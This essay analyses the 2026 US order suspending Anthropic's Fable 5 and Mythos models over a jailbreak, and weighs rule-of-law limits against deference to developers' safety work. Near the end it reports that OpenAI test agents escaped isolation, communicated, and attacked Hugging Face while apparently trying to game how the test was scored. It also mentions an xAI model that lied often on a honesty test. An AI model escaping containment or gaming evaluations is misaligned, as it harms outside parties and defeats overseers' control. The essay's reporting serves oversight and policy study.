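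A company with an interest in the outcome may still be telling the truth, so the sensible response is to check its claims independently. Anthropic's central claim was that weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Anyone with the report and a subscription to those models could test this, so it is the part of Anthropic's case that depends least on the company's honesty.

### What a company that asked for regulation does owe

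A narrower position is still defensible. A company that has asked the government for a power to block dangerous models, and has warned that its own may be among them, cannot object merely because the government blocks one of its models. It has to obey the order while contesting it, and to argue from conditions that it set out beforehand and would also defend on behalf of a rival. If officials follow a process that meets those conditions, the company has to accept some wrong decisions, just as someone who wants cities to decide on zoning has to accept some bad zoning. When someone reports a flaw in its safeguards, the company should bear the burden of showing that the flaw is minor until the report has been checked.

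The company can accept regulation without deferring to the officials, since it may still think they are mistaken and say so. This argument also has little bearing on the Pentagon dispute.

By this standard, Anthropic did most of what it owed once the letter had arrived. Its decision to let the officials' 90-minute deadline pass before then is harder to defend. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call, and a company can't show that a flaw is minor without knowing which flaw officials mean. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the finding, and by that evening Anthropic was able to describe the technique in public. Anthropic had written two days earlier of "very real risks to cybersecurity", and it could have taken the product down for a weekend, under protest, while both sides reviewed the evidence. That would have cost it money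 and set a precedent that officials can recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people with a phone call, but it would have been more consistent with everything else the company had said.

Officials can fairly ask a company to keep a model off the market while it proves its case, but then they have to examine the proof. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Some of that time was spent building and testing a new filter, and some of it, if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, was spent on a danger that never existed.

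## The case that supporting regulation is not consent to every order

Anthropic's defenders can admit that it asked for officials to have the power to block models. They claim that people support a power for some purpose and on some conditions, and can consistently object when officials ignore that purpose or those conditions. For example, the residents who let Wiblin's fire chief close streets for public safety did not consent to the bribes.

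Bribery makes the case too easy, because everyone is against it whatever they think about closing streets. Other things the chief might do are closer to the events of June:

1. He closes a street because he smells gas, and the smell turns out to come from a restaurant's bins.
2. He closes a street, gives no proper explanation and reopens it two and a half weeks later.
3. He closes the street where one of his critics keeps a shop.

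The residents have to accept the first closure, because a chief who always waits until he is certain will one day wait too long. They can oppose the third as they would oppose a bribe. The second is harder to judge, because to outsiders it could be either of the others. Anthropic's complaint on 12 June was mostly of this second kind. Many of the conditions that legal thinkers place on official power help outsiders tell an honest mistake from an abuse.

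### Fuller's eight requirements

These conditions are usually called the rule of law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), the basic requirement is that officials use power within "a constraining framework of well-established public norms", rather than ad hoc or according to their own preferences. In 1689 John Locke contrasted standing laws with "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees", which leave people exposed to a ruler's "sudden thoughts".

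Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, turned the idea into a list of eight requirements in *The Morality of Law* (1964). Each corresponds to a way that his fictional King Rex, who is well-meaning but incompetent, fails to make laws for his subjects. *Natural Law as Professional Ethics* (Luban 2000) sets out all eight. The June order was a private letter to one firm and took effect immediately. It does badly on some of the requirements and passably on others.

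| Requirement | What officials should do | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Govern through rules, not case by case | The letter named two models from one company |
| Publicity | Let people read the rules that bind them | Lutnick wrote privately, and the public heard of it from Anthropic |
| Prospectivity | Announce a rule before applying it | Anthropic released the models on Tuesday and learned on Friday that it needed a licence |
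| Clarity | Make the rules understandable | The ban was clear, but Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics of the danger |
| Consistency | Avoid contradictory demands | The letter made none |
| Practicability | Demand only what people can do | Anthropic could not check nationality, so it could obey only by cutting everyone off |
| Stability | Avoid changing the rules too often | Lutnick relaxed the controls after 14 days and lifted them after 18 |
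| Congruence | Apply the rules as announced | No announced rule covered such a model, so there was little to depart from |

Generality matters most here, and it is easy to misread. A judge fines one driver and an inspector closes one kitchen, but both apply general rules. Fuller objects to officials who issue orders with no rules behind them. Critics therefore need to show more than that the letter went to a single company. They need to show that, on the Monday before the release, Anthropic could not have looked up what would get its model pulled.

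The Commerce Department can answer in part that the regulations allowing it to send "is informed" letters are public. But a company can't use them to plan, because they require a licence whenever the department tells the company it needs one.

Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, puts more weight on generality. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the day after the order, he argues that if advanced cyber capabilities justified the controls, the administration should have been sending letters to other labs too, because like cases call for like treatment. This follows only if the other labs' models were about as dangerous and as poorly guarded, which was the point in dispute. A general rule can restrict a single firm if only that firm has crossed the threshold, but officials could have said what the threshold was so that OpenAI and Google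 could tell whether their next models would cross it.

Frazier also says that no one saw the order coming, which is a little strong. He mentions scholars who had warned that export law might one day be applied to AI models, and officials say they had already threatened Anthropic with export controls in the dispute over who should receive the earlier Mythos model. But Anthropic could have learned from that threat only what might happen if it displeased officials, not how good its safeguards had to be.

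Instability also harms people outside the dispute. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days.

### Why officials should bother

Some of Fuller's critics, including the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, replied that his requirements are only advice on how to be effective. Hart observed that there are also rules for effective poisoning, and nobody calls them a morality. On this view the June order needs little defence because it worked.

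As Luban reads him, Fuller answers that governing by law is usually less efficient than telling people what to do, as a manager does. A government that chooses law gives up some efficiency because general rules leave people to run their own affairs. Luban compares this to a teacher who questions her students instead of lecturing. She covers less, but they learn to work things out for themselves. Fuller describes the result as a bond of reciprocity, in which citizens follow the announced rules and officials promise to judge them by those rules.

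In practice, an AI company can know when its safeguards are finished if it builds them to a published standard, but not if it builds them to satisfy an official. In the second case, it will sensibly put some of its effort into pleasing the official. After Lutnick reserved the right on 26 June to change the list of approved Mythos users at any time, Anthropic was dealing with a government that acted much more like a manager than a lawgiver.

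Fuller thought the bond could extend beyond written rules. In a passage quoted on the blog Cafe Hayek (DBx 2021), he says a government must also respect expectations that its past conduct has justifiably created. That would help Anthropic if, as the company says, the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. But officials who gave that approval before Amazon's report could hardly have been promising to ignore the report.

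### Davis on discretion

Fuller was writing mainly about rules, whereas the June order was a single decision by a cabinet secretary. Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, wrote about such decisions in *Discretionary Justice* (1969). He did not want to abolish official discretion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him as calling theories that treat all of it as arbitrary "extravagant" and "absurd". His work therefore doesn't support objecting to the June order merely because it was discretionary.

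In his review of *Discretionary Justice*, the sociologist Albert Reiss (1970) summarises Davis's view that governments should remove the discretion they don't need and confine, structure and check the rest. Davis wanted the optimum amount of each for a given power, not the maximum.

Confining discretion means setting limits on it, mainly through rules. In June that would have meant a published statement of which capabilities, and what sort of jailbreak, could make a model subject to licensing, but there was no such statement.

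Structuring concerns how officials decide within those limits, and Davis relied chiefly on openness. The June order did poorly on that measure. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026) reprints Anthropic's 12 June statement, in which the company said that the government had so far given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

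Checking discretion means having someone else review the decision. Under Secretary Kessler told Congress that other departments had not formally reviewed this one. The courts could have, but they are slow, and the customer's lawsuit was a week old when Lutnick lifted the controls.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks Fuller's list needs a second list beside it, about procedure. He has in mind detainees whose lawyers want a hearing where they can argue their case and examine the evidence. A company with a suspended product has lost far less than a prisoner, so it can fairly expect less procedure. Anthropic got a hearing of sorts, because Amodei joined three calls with senior officials before the letter arrived. It fared much worse on access to the government's evidence.

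Davis's remark that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate" applies to the whole informal system of that summer. If officials can excuse any developer they like, they can punish one by not excusing it, and nobody outside will be able to prove that they did.

Reiss complains that Davis offers no evidence that his remedies reduce injustice and never explains how to find the optimum. He guesses that openness protects people best but is also the easiest remedy to subvert, as when a judge moves the real business of a trial from the courtroom into chambers. An agency could likewise publish a long, careful statement of reasons that had nothing to do with why it acted. Still, critics could test that statement, whereas Lutnick's letter gave them very little to test.

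### A critic with no stake in Anthropic's proposals

These complaints are harder to dismiss because they don't come only from Anthropic and people who share its fears. They also come from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that has a low opinion of those fears. Writing for EFF in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) blame Anthropic for feeding public anxiety about Mythos and think the model isn't dangerous enough to warrant special export controls.

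Noble and McSherry ask that AI policy respond to real risks, reflect how the technology actually works, and burden people no more than is needed to protect the public. They think the June order failed on all three counts. Officials put one company's models under export controls, while other models with similar cyber abilities were subject only to a voluntary scheme that let developers submit them for testing 30 days before release. Noble and McSherry accept that the risks may eventually justify limited regulation, as long as the rules are "rational and evenhanded".

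The two words in their title refer to different faults. A tax inspector who audits a critic out of spite is retaliating, even if the critic really has been cheating. Another inspector may be foolish but impartial. A foolish official needs better evidence, but someone else should decide in place of a vindictive one. Noble and McSherry say firmly that the Pentagon's sanctions were retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits, but they leave open whether the June controls were another punishment or "simply a misguided security measure".

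EFF isn't neutral, however. It fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, and it filed a court brief against the Pentagon's designation. It would probably have opposed export controls on Fable 5 even if officials had prepared them carefully. The article also wrongly describes the June order as an executive order, and its claim that other models were comparable depends on technical facts that officials dispute. But it is still good evidence that people who think Anthropic exaggerates the danger, and who have no interest in its proposals, ask for much the same conditions as Anthropic does.

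Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, technology policy analysts who are critical of Anthropic's regulatory strategy, agree. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes them as objecting to "arbitrary, unexplained" export controls, which they expect will lead companies to release new models more slowly. That argument won't persuade everyone, since many people who worry about AI would welcome the delay.

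### Do the conditions excuse a company from everything?

Hardly any government fully meets all eight of Fuller's requirements, and he regarded them mostly as ideals to approach by degrees. A firm with good lawyers can therefore almost always find one that officials have not fully met. The worry has some basis in Anthropic's own conduct. In October, safety advocates said that the company's draft bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

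The best way to test whether an advocate is sincere is to ask which orders she would dislike but still have to obey without complaint. Suppose Congress has passed a law that lets an agency block models above a published threshold of danger, and an outside tester reports that Anthropic's newest model is above it. The agency shows the company the results, hears its answer, and orders the model off the market, giving written reasons. Anthropic's engineers are sure that the tester has misread the data. The company may appeal and publish tests of its own. But it can't say that this isn't the regulation it asked for, because if it would say so even in this case, its support for regulation was worth nothing.

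That order is unrealistically tidy. In a more realistic case, the written reasons run to two pages, the hearing lasts an hour, and a rival's similar model passed the year before under a different tester. A sincere advocate has to accept this order too, because she asked for a power that people would run. She can press for longer hearings next time. She has an objection of principle only when a condition is missing altogether, as the published threshold was in June, or when firms are treated too differently for it to be an accident.

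It also matters whether outsiders can tell that a condition has failed. The four qualities that Anthropic asked for in a statutory process differ in this respect. An outsider can check whether officials published a standard and gave reasons, which covers most of "transparent" and "clear". "Fair" is vaguer, though it helps to compare how officials treat other firms. An outsider can also check "grounded in technical facts" if it means that officials must examine the technical evidence and explain their reasoning. But if it means that they must reach the right technical answer, any company that disputes the answer has a veto.

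Anyone who appeals to the rule of law also accepts the obligations it places on the governed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule of law includes the idea that citizens should comply with legal norms they disagree with and accept legal determinations of their rights and duties. A company can't cite Fuller against the Commerce Department in June and then treat an adverse court ruling as just an opinion.

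### Can a fast-moving danger wait for a statute?

Officials believed on 12 June that anyone with a subscription could turn Fable 5 into a hacking tool. If they were right, the damage might have come over the weekend, and Anthropic couldn't reasonably have expected Lutnick to leave the model on sale until Congress passed a law on blocking AI models. This is a serious objection to Anthropic's demand for a statutory process, and it is partly right. Congress was responsible for passing such a law and hadn't done so, so the lack of a statute is, by itself, a reason to criticize Congress rather than Lutnick.

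But a statute can be quick to use even if it is slow to pass. Legislators can provide for emergencies in advance by letting officials act first and explain soon afterwards. Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but they must write down why the matter couldn't wait, and the order lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. Export law also allows quick action through the interim controls that the Commerce Department cited, though according to the Harvard Law Review essay, it is uncertain whether the department's powers cover this kind of access to a model.

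Even if Lutnick was right to act that afternoon, he could have given reasons within a few days, set a date for the controls to end, and asked someone outside his department to review the evidence. None of this required an act of Congress. It would have been enough to write that officials had a report of a jailbreak, did not yet know how much of the model's ability it exposed, and were suspending access for ten days while a named body found out. Not knowing yet is a good reason to suspend something dangerous for a short time, but it becomes a weaker reason every day, and somebody should have the answer by the third week.

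Officials might answer that they couldn't explain themselves without helping attackers. That is a good reason to keep the details of the jailbreak from the public, but a poor reason to keep them from Anthropic, which already had Amazon's finding and was the only party able to fix the flaw. Frazier concedes that governments often have to withhold or delay news of enforcement, but he objects to doing so when millions of people are losing a tool they use.

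Intelligence is a harder case. If the real worry was that a China-linked group had used Mythos, as one report said, explaining it might have exposed a source. A commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that officials should have released some of any such evidence, because export controls should be based on evidence. Even if they could release none of it, they could perhaps have shown it to a few people at Anthropic. Chatham House mentions reports that the company's engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos against foreign adversaries, so some of its staff could presumably handle secrets.

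The longer-term problem with emergency powers is that they tend to outlast the emergency. Towards the end of the Second World War, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that the style of administration a war requires must not carry over into peacetime. AI has no clear equivalent to the end of a war. Developers release new models every few months, Anthropic itself expects people to keep finding jailbreaks, and an official could call each new model or jailbreak an emergency. Nobody would then use the ordinary procedure. A sensible emergency power would therefore expire automatically, and officials would need new evidence to renew it.

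The drawback of a suspension that expires is that some model will turn out to be as dangerous as officials feared, but will go back on sale before they can prove it. Someone who thinks a single such release could be catastrophic will reasonably want the suspension to last until the company proves its model safe. A law could set that rule in advance, so that a developer would at least know before the launch what it had to prove and to whom.

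### Obeying under protest

The argument from conditions supports objecting to an order but not disobeying it. Anthropic was right to obey in June while it objected, because a blocking power won't stop any of the companies it is meant for if they obey only when they agree. A mistaken order is also usually easier to put right than a mistaken refusal to obey. If officials suspend a safe model by mistake, they can restore it after customers have lost some weeks of use, but if a company keeps a dangerous model running, the harm may be impossible to undo.

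Fuller thought that the duty to follow the rules depends on officials keeping their side of a bond, a view that sometimes supports people who want to disobey. But in the passage that Luban quotes, the duty disappears only when government has "finally and completely ruptured" that bond. One bad letter, in a country with open courts, falls far short of that. Fuller's work better supports those who obey and complain. He distinguished respect for authority from fidelity to law, and remarked that Rex's subjects stayed loyal to Rex but could not be faithful to his law, since he never made any. By the same reasoning, a company can respect the Commerce Secretary's authority, switch off its models when he tells it to, and still say that he was not applying any law it could have followed beforehand.

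However, Anthropic's obedience doesn't prove that its support for regulation was sincere. Lutnick had warned of criminal penalties, so a company that opposed all regulation would have obeyed too.

Anthropic refused in February to drop its two limits on military use, but it was refusing a customer's terms. No one had yet ordered it to supply the Pentagon without those limits. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, as he threatened, the company would have had to choose between obeying under protest and breaking the law. Fuller's and Davis's conditions would not have helped it much. Congress could pass a clear, public and even-handed statute that required AI companies to assist with mass surveillance, and Amodei's objection would be just as strong. To justify refusing such an order, he would need to argue that the act itself is wrong.

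## The case that regulators should defer to a company's own safety work

By the afternoon of 12 June, officials had spent about a day with Amazon's findings on Fable 5. Anthropic had built the model, designed its safeguards and organised thousands of hours of attempts to break them. The officials prevailed when the two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. The case for deference is that Anthropic's judgment should have prevailed because it knew more. Since this argument rests on knowledge, a developer that had fought every rule could make it just as well as one that had asked for regulation.

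### What a developer knows that an inspector doesn't

Even critics of the AI companies accept part of this case. Gallagher wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project, a group that tracks broken promises by AI developers. She accepts that there was a reasonable case for letting the companies lead, since they understood their systems best and ordinary regulation could not keep pace.

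The best evidence for the argument comes from older industries. The criminologist John Braithwaite interviewed more than 200 senior executives at large international companies, along with many officials. His *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) describes an American drug company's subsidiary in Australia. Headquarters sent three inspectors there twice a year, unannounced, and they stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect him.

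Company inspectors could also do things that officials could not. One quality manager suspected that when a test showed a drug at 80% strength, his laboratory staff would assume the test was wrong and write down 100%. So he occasionally slipped weak samples in among the others to see whether anyone would report them. Government inspectors had no legal power to do this. Employees also talked more freely to colleagues. An executive told Braithwaite that employees had instructions to answer only what government inspectors asked and volunteer nothing, but the company's own compliance staff could ask anyone anything.

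AI developers have similar advantages. They can test a model with its safeguards removed, study how customers use it, and retrain it when they find a fault. Anthropic built the new filter that preceded the end of the June controls, and no official could have built it.

Deference might also give companies a reason to do good safety work. Suppose two developers want to release similar models, and one has spent a year testing while the other has spent a weekend. If the regulator treats them alike, the first has gained nothing from the extra testing, and its investors will notice. Voluntary safety work has also had some results. In a post on its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) says that the policy led it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

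But Braithwaite did not conclude that governments should trust companies. He writes that a company may be more capable than the government of regulating itself, but not necessarily more willing. Left to itself, it will stop the violations that cost it money. It will even stop some that are profitable in the short run, because it wants its employees to take the rules seriously. But it will commonly ignore more expensive recommendations.

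### Trust that a regulator can withdraw

Braithwaite wanted to use the company's knowledge without relying on its goodwill. He called his scheme enforced self-regulation, and it works like this:

1. The government makes each large firm write safety rules to fit its own circumstances.
2. An agency invites comments from the public, then approves the rules or sends them back as too weak.
3. The firm pays for its own inspectors, and the agency checks that they are independent and tough.
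4. If managers overrule the inspectors, the firm's compliance director must tell the agency, and commits a crime by keeping quiet.
5. A firm that breaks its own approved rules breaks the law.

A decade later he and Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, made this part of a wider theory. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argue that regulators should adjust their methods to how a firm behaves. They picture a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion, which regulators use most, forms the broad base, followed by warnings, fines, prosecution and, at the top, the loss of the firm's licence. A regulator begins near the base, moves up when the firm misbehaves and comes back down when it improves. They borrow the name "tit-for-tat" for this approach and describe it as "provokable but forgiving". They expect an agency that can impose severe penalties to need them rarely.

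This rewards a well-behaved firm with lighter treatment but doesn't require the regulator to believe whatever the firm says. Delegation, in their words, should be "neither wholesale nor unconditional".

American AI regulation had large gaps in 2026. Under SB 53, California could fine developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks, but no official could send a framework back for being too weak. The federal government had a voluntary testing scheme, followed by the June order.

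In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2007), Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, two British scholars of regulation, complain that approaches of this kind say little about how to detect violations. This gap matters a great deal for AI, because a regulator who plays tit-for-tat has to notice when a company cheats, and most of the evidence is inside that company.

A regulator who cooperates closely with a firm may also end up serving the firm's interests. Ayres and Braithwaite propose guarding against this by giving citizens' groups a formal role in the process. A critical article, *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they underestimate how many ways interest groups can get what they want.

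### Aircraft and workplaces

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft makers certify parts of their employers' designs on its behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 by November 2016. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

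In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing knew more about MCAS than the FAA did, as one would expect from the argument from knowledge. According to the House transportation committee's final report of September 2020, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and called the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test but didn't tell the FAA. The committee also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

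This doesn't show that delegation always fails, since the FAA was also delegating throughout the decade before the crashes, when hardly anyone died on American passenger airlines. The FAA also made poor use of what it knew. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Still, the people who knew most about the danger worked for the company that would lose money if they spoke up, and the same is true of the people who know most about a frontier model.

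Workplace safety regulators practice a milder kind of deference. Since 1982 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run its Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempt qualifying worksites from routine inspections. To reach the top tier, a site must have a sound safety system and injury rates below its industry's average. OSHA still investigates complaints and deaths at these sites.

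OSHA has said that injury rates at these sites average about half those of their industries. But it chose the sites partly for their low rates, so the comparison can't show that the programme made anyone safer. *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the number of sites had grown from 1,039 to 2,174 in five years and that OSHA had no proper measures of the programme's effect. It also found that OSHA's controls were too weak to ensure that only qualified sites took part.

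We know more about what the exempt sites missed by not being inspected. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it hadn't. Inspection cut injury claims by 9.4% and their cost by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs. The workplaces were in dangerous industries, so a site with a strong safety record might gain less from inspection. But if inspections do this much good, exempting a firm could mean more injuries, and the regulator should be sure that the firm has earned the exemption.

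### How well AI companies have kept their promises

The earliest big test was a set of eight promises that AI companies made to the White House, starting in July 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each of 16 companies had kept them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

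These scores probably understate what the companies did. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a firm may have good reasons not to publish its security details. But a regulator deciding whether to defer can't count work it hasn't seen, and as Wang and colleagues point out, the White House had set up no way of checking.

Many promises are also too vague to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the written safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored 54%. The scores are low partly because AI safety is a young field judged by the standards of older ones, and they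 measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. But the researchers found phrases like "may consider" attached to decisions as large as whether to pause development, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its word.

A breach is easier to see when the promise is precise. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later it released one that scored 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher also describes a dispute over a February 2026 OpenAI model that the company had rated highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said this rating triggered further safeguards under OpenAI's own rules, and OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question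 before the release.

Companies can also change their promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies' own accounts of the revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% on a more generous standard. Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. These findings call for some caution because an AI model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, no second person coded independently, and the study counted a commitment as weaker if it became stronger in one way and weaker in another. Anthropic does rather well on disclosure, since it has published a marked-up comparison with almost every new version since May 2025.

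The broadest of these assessments is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and three companies failed. The reviewers found that all of the top four companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to agreed danger thresholds. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of the index's indicators is whether a company answered the institute's survey, so the grades are better treated as informed opinion than as measurement. The index also marks down the Chinese developers for leaving safety entirely to the government, which it calls "complete passivity". A company that defers too much to government can end up with no safety work for anyone to examine.

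Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic had the highest grade in the index and the highest score from Stelling and colleagues, so if any developer has earned deference, Anthropic probably has. It also has a long public record of revising its own rules, and three of those revisions loosened a promise in ways a regulator would want to know about.

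In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted in its log of policy changes that it had finished a round of dangerous-capability tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. The new version of the policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic said that rushing made the tests worse, which may well be true.

In May 2025, shortly before applying a stricter level of protection called ASL-3 for the first time, Anthropic changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the exception had covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change a minor revision.

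The February 2026 change was much larger. The new policy dropped the old one's implied commitment to pause development if Anthropic couldn't make a model safe enough. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company also moved its most demanding security standard, meant to stop theft by foreign governments, from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept every protection already in place and promised regular public reports on risk.

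Anthropic publicly gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying more bluntly that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

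Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it, because they thought it more honest than leaving in place a promise the company would not follow in practice. They also note that the policy had always contained an escape clause. That is a fair defence, but it does not help the case for deference, because hardly anybody seems to have understood the promise that way. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. If people who followed Anthropic closely misread its most famous promise for more than two years, a busy official could easily have done the same.

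Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Declaring that a model had crossed the line could mean a ruinous delay. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure, and he may be right. But the people who ran the tests also interpreted the ambiguous results, and they worked for a company that would suffer if they found that a model had crossed the line. A regulator who defers to them has no independent source to check their conclusions against.

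An official who looked to Anthropic's policy in June for guidance on a hacking tool would also probably have found no threshold to apply. According to Williams and Freund, the February revision removed the policy's references to cyber operations, which had been a capability under assessment, and did not explain why. Anthropic's log of the versions from then until the June order has no entry about restoring them. Anthropic announced Mythos two months after the revision and, to its credit, withheld it from the public, which was more than its policy required. But that decision depended on the judgment of the people in charge, and an official can't rely on a company's judgment the way he can rely on a rule.

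### When a developer's own safeguards failed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks by themselves) and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. They seem mostly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored.

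A few weeks earlier, reviewers for the AI Safety Index had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, so it was not unusually careless by the industry's standards. It knew more about its agents than any official could have, and it still did not foresee what they would do. Developers do know more than regulators, which is the basis of the argument from knowledge, but on a hard enough question they can still know too little to be relied on.

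The investigation showed some of the benefits of cooperation. OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety group. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and received more than a thousand full records of what the agents had done. A hostile inspector might have waited months for the same access. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

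But OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could study, left earlier incidents out of scope, and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also says that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced its judgment during drafting and editing. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong version, a reader asks for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The board can investigate without an airline's invitation, so it doesn't have to worry about discouraging future invitations.

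One incident during a test can help us understand what officials can learn afterwards when they depend on the company's consent, but it isn't enough to estimate how often developers' safeguards fail.

### Sincerity

Many people who would trust Anthropic are impressed less by its tests than by Dario Amodei, who seems to mean what he says. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, wrote *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in response to Amodei's September call to slow AI development. Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but says this is no reason to leave the decision to him.

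Karpf argues that commercial pressure bends good intentions in predictable ways. Amodei says that the race between companies makes serious harm more likely, but his company is winning that race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf infers that Amodei's worry is real but comes second to the business, and that Amodei will revise his proposals if they get in Anthropic's way. Karpf is equally sceptical of Amodei's plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. He says that bank supervisors have power because the law puts them inside banks, whereas evaluators who depend on the company would be more like the accountants who approved Enron's books.

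Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. A law that let the government block its models could seriously hurt the company, as it discovered in June. But Karpf's main point doesn't depend on this. A sincere person can be wrong or be outvoted by his board. He can also leave, and the regulator would then be deferring to his successor. The February revision also fits Karpf's account quite well, since competition could have weakened the promise without anyone acting in bad faith.

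Anthropic does not ask for this kind of trust. Its policy page says that AI companies "shouldn't be the only ones deciding whether their systems are safe", and that the industry alone should not govern the technology. A regulator who deferred to Anthropic on everything would have to accept this statement too, which would mean no longer deferring on everything.

### Weighing the evidence without accepting the verdict

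Suppose a surgeon invents an operation, tells the hospital's board that it is safe, and hands over the records of 200 patients. The board should take the records seriously even though she stands to gain, but her expertise alone isn't enough reason to approve the operation. The board can ask how many patients she left out and have another surgeon read the files. It may then reach a decision she dislikes, based mostly on her own data.

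A regulator can give weight to a developer's evidence without deferring to its conclusion. Most of the sound arguments for deference support only giving weight to the evidence. The developer knows more about its model and tests it for longer, which is a reason to want its results. But knowing how a model works doesn't give anyone the authority to accept the remaining risk on behalf of the strangers who will bear much of it.

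How much weight the evidence deserves depends on how the company produced it. The cases above suggest four things that a regulator should look for:

1. The company wrote down before the test what result would count as failure, and did not move the line afterwards. xAI's exception for coding models fails this.
2. Outsiders can repeat the test, or at least see all the results and not a selection. Anthropic's claim that weaker models could match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report does well here.
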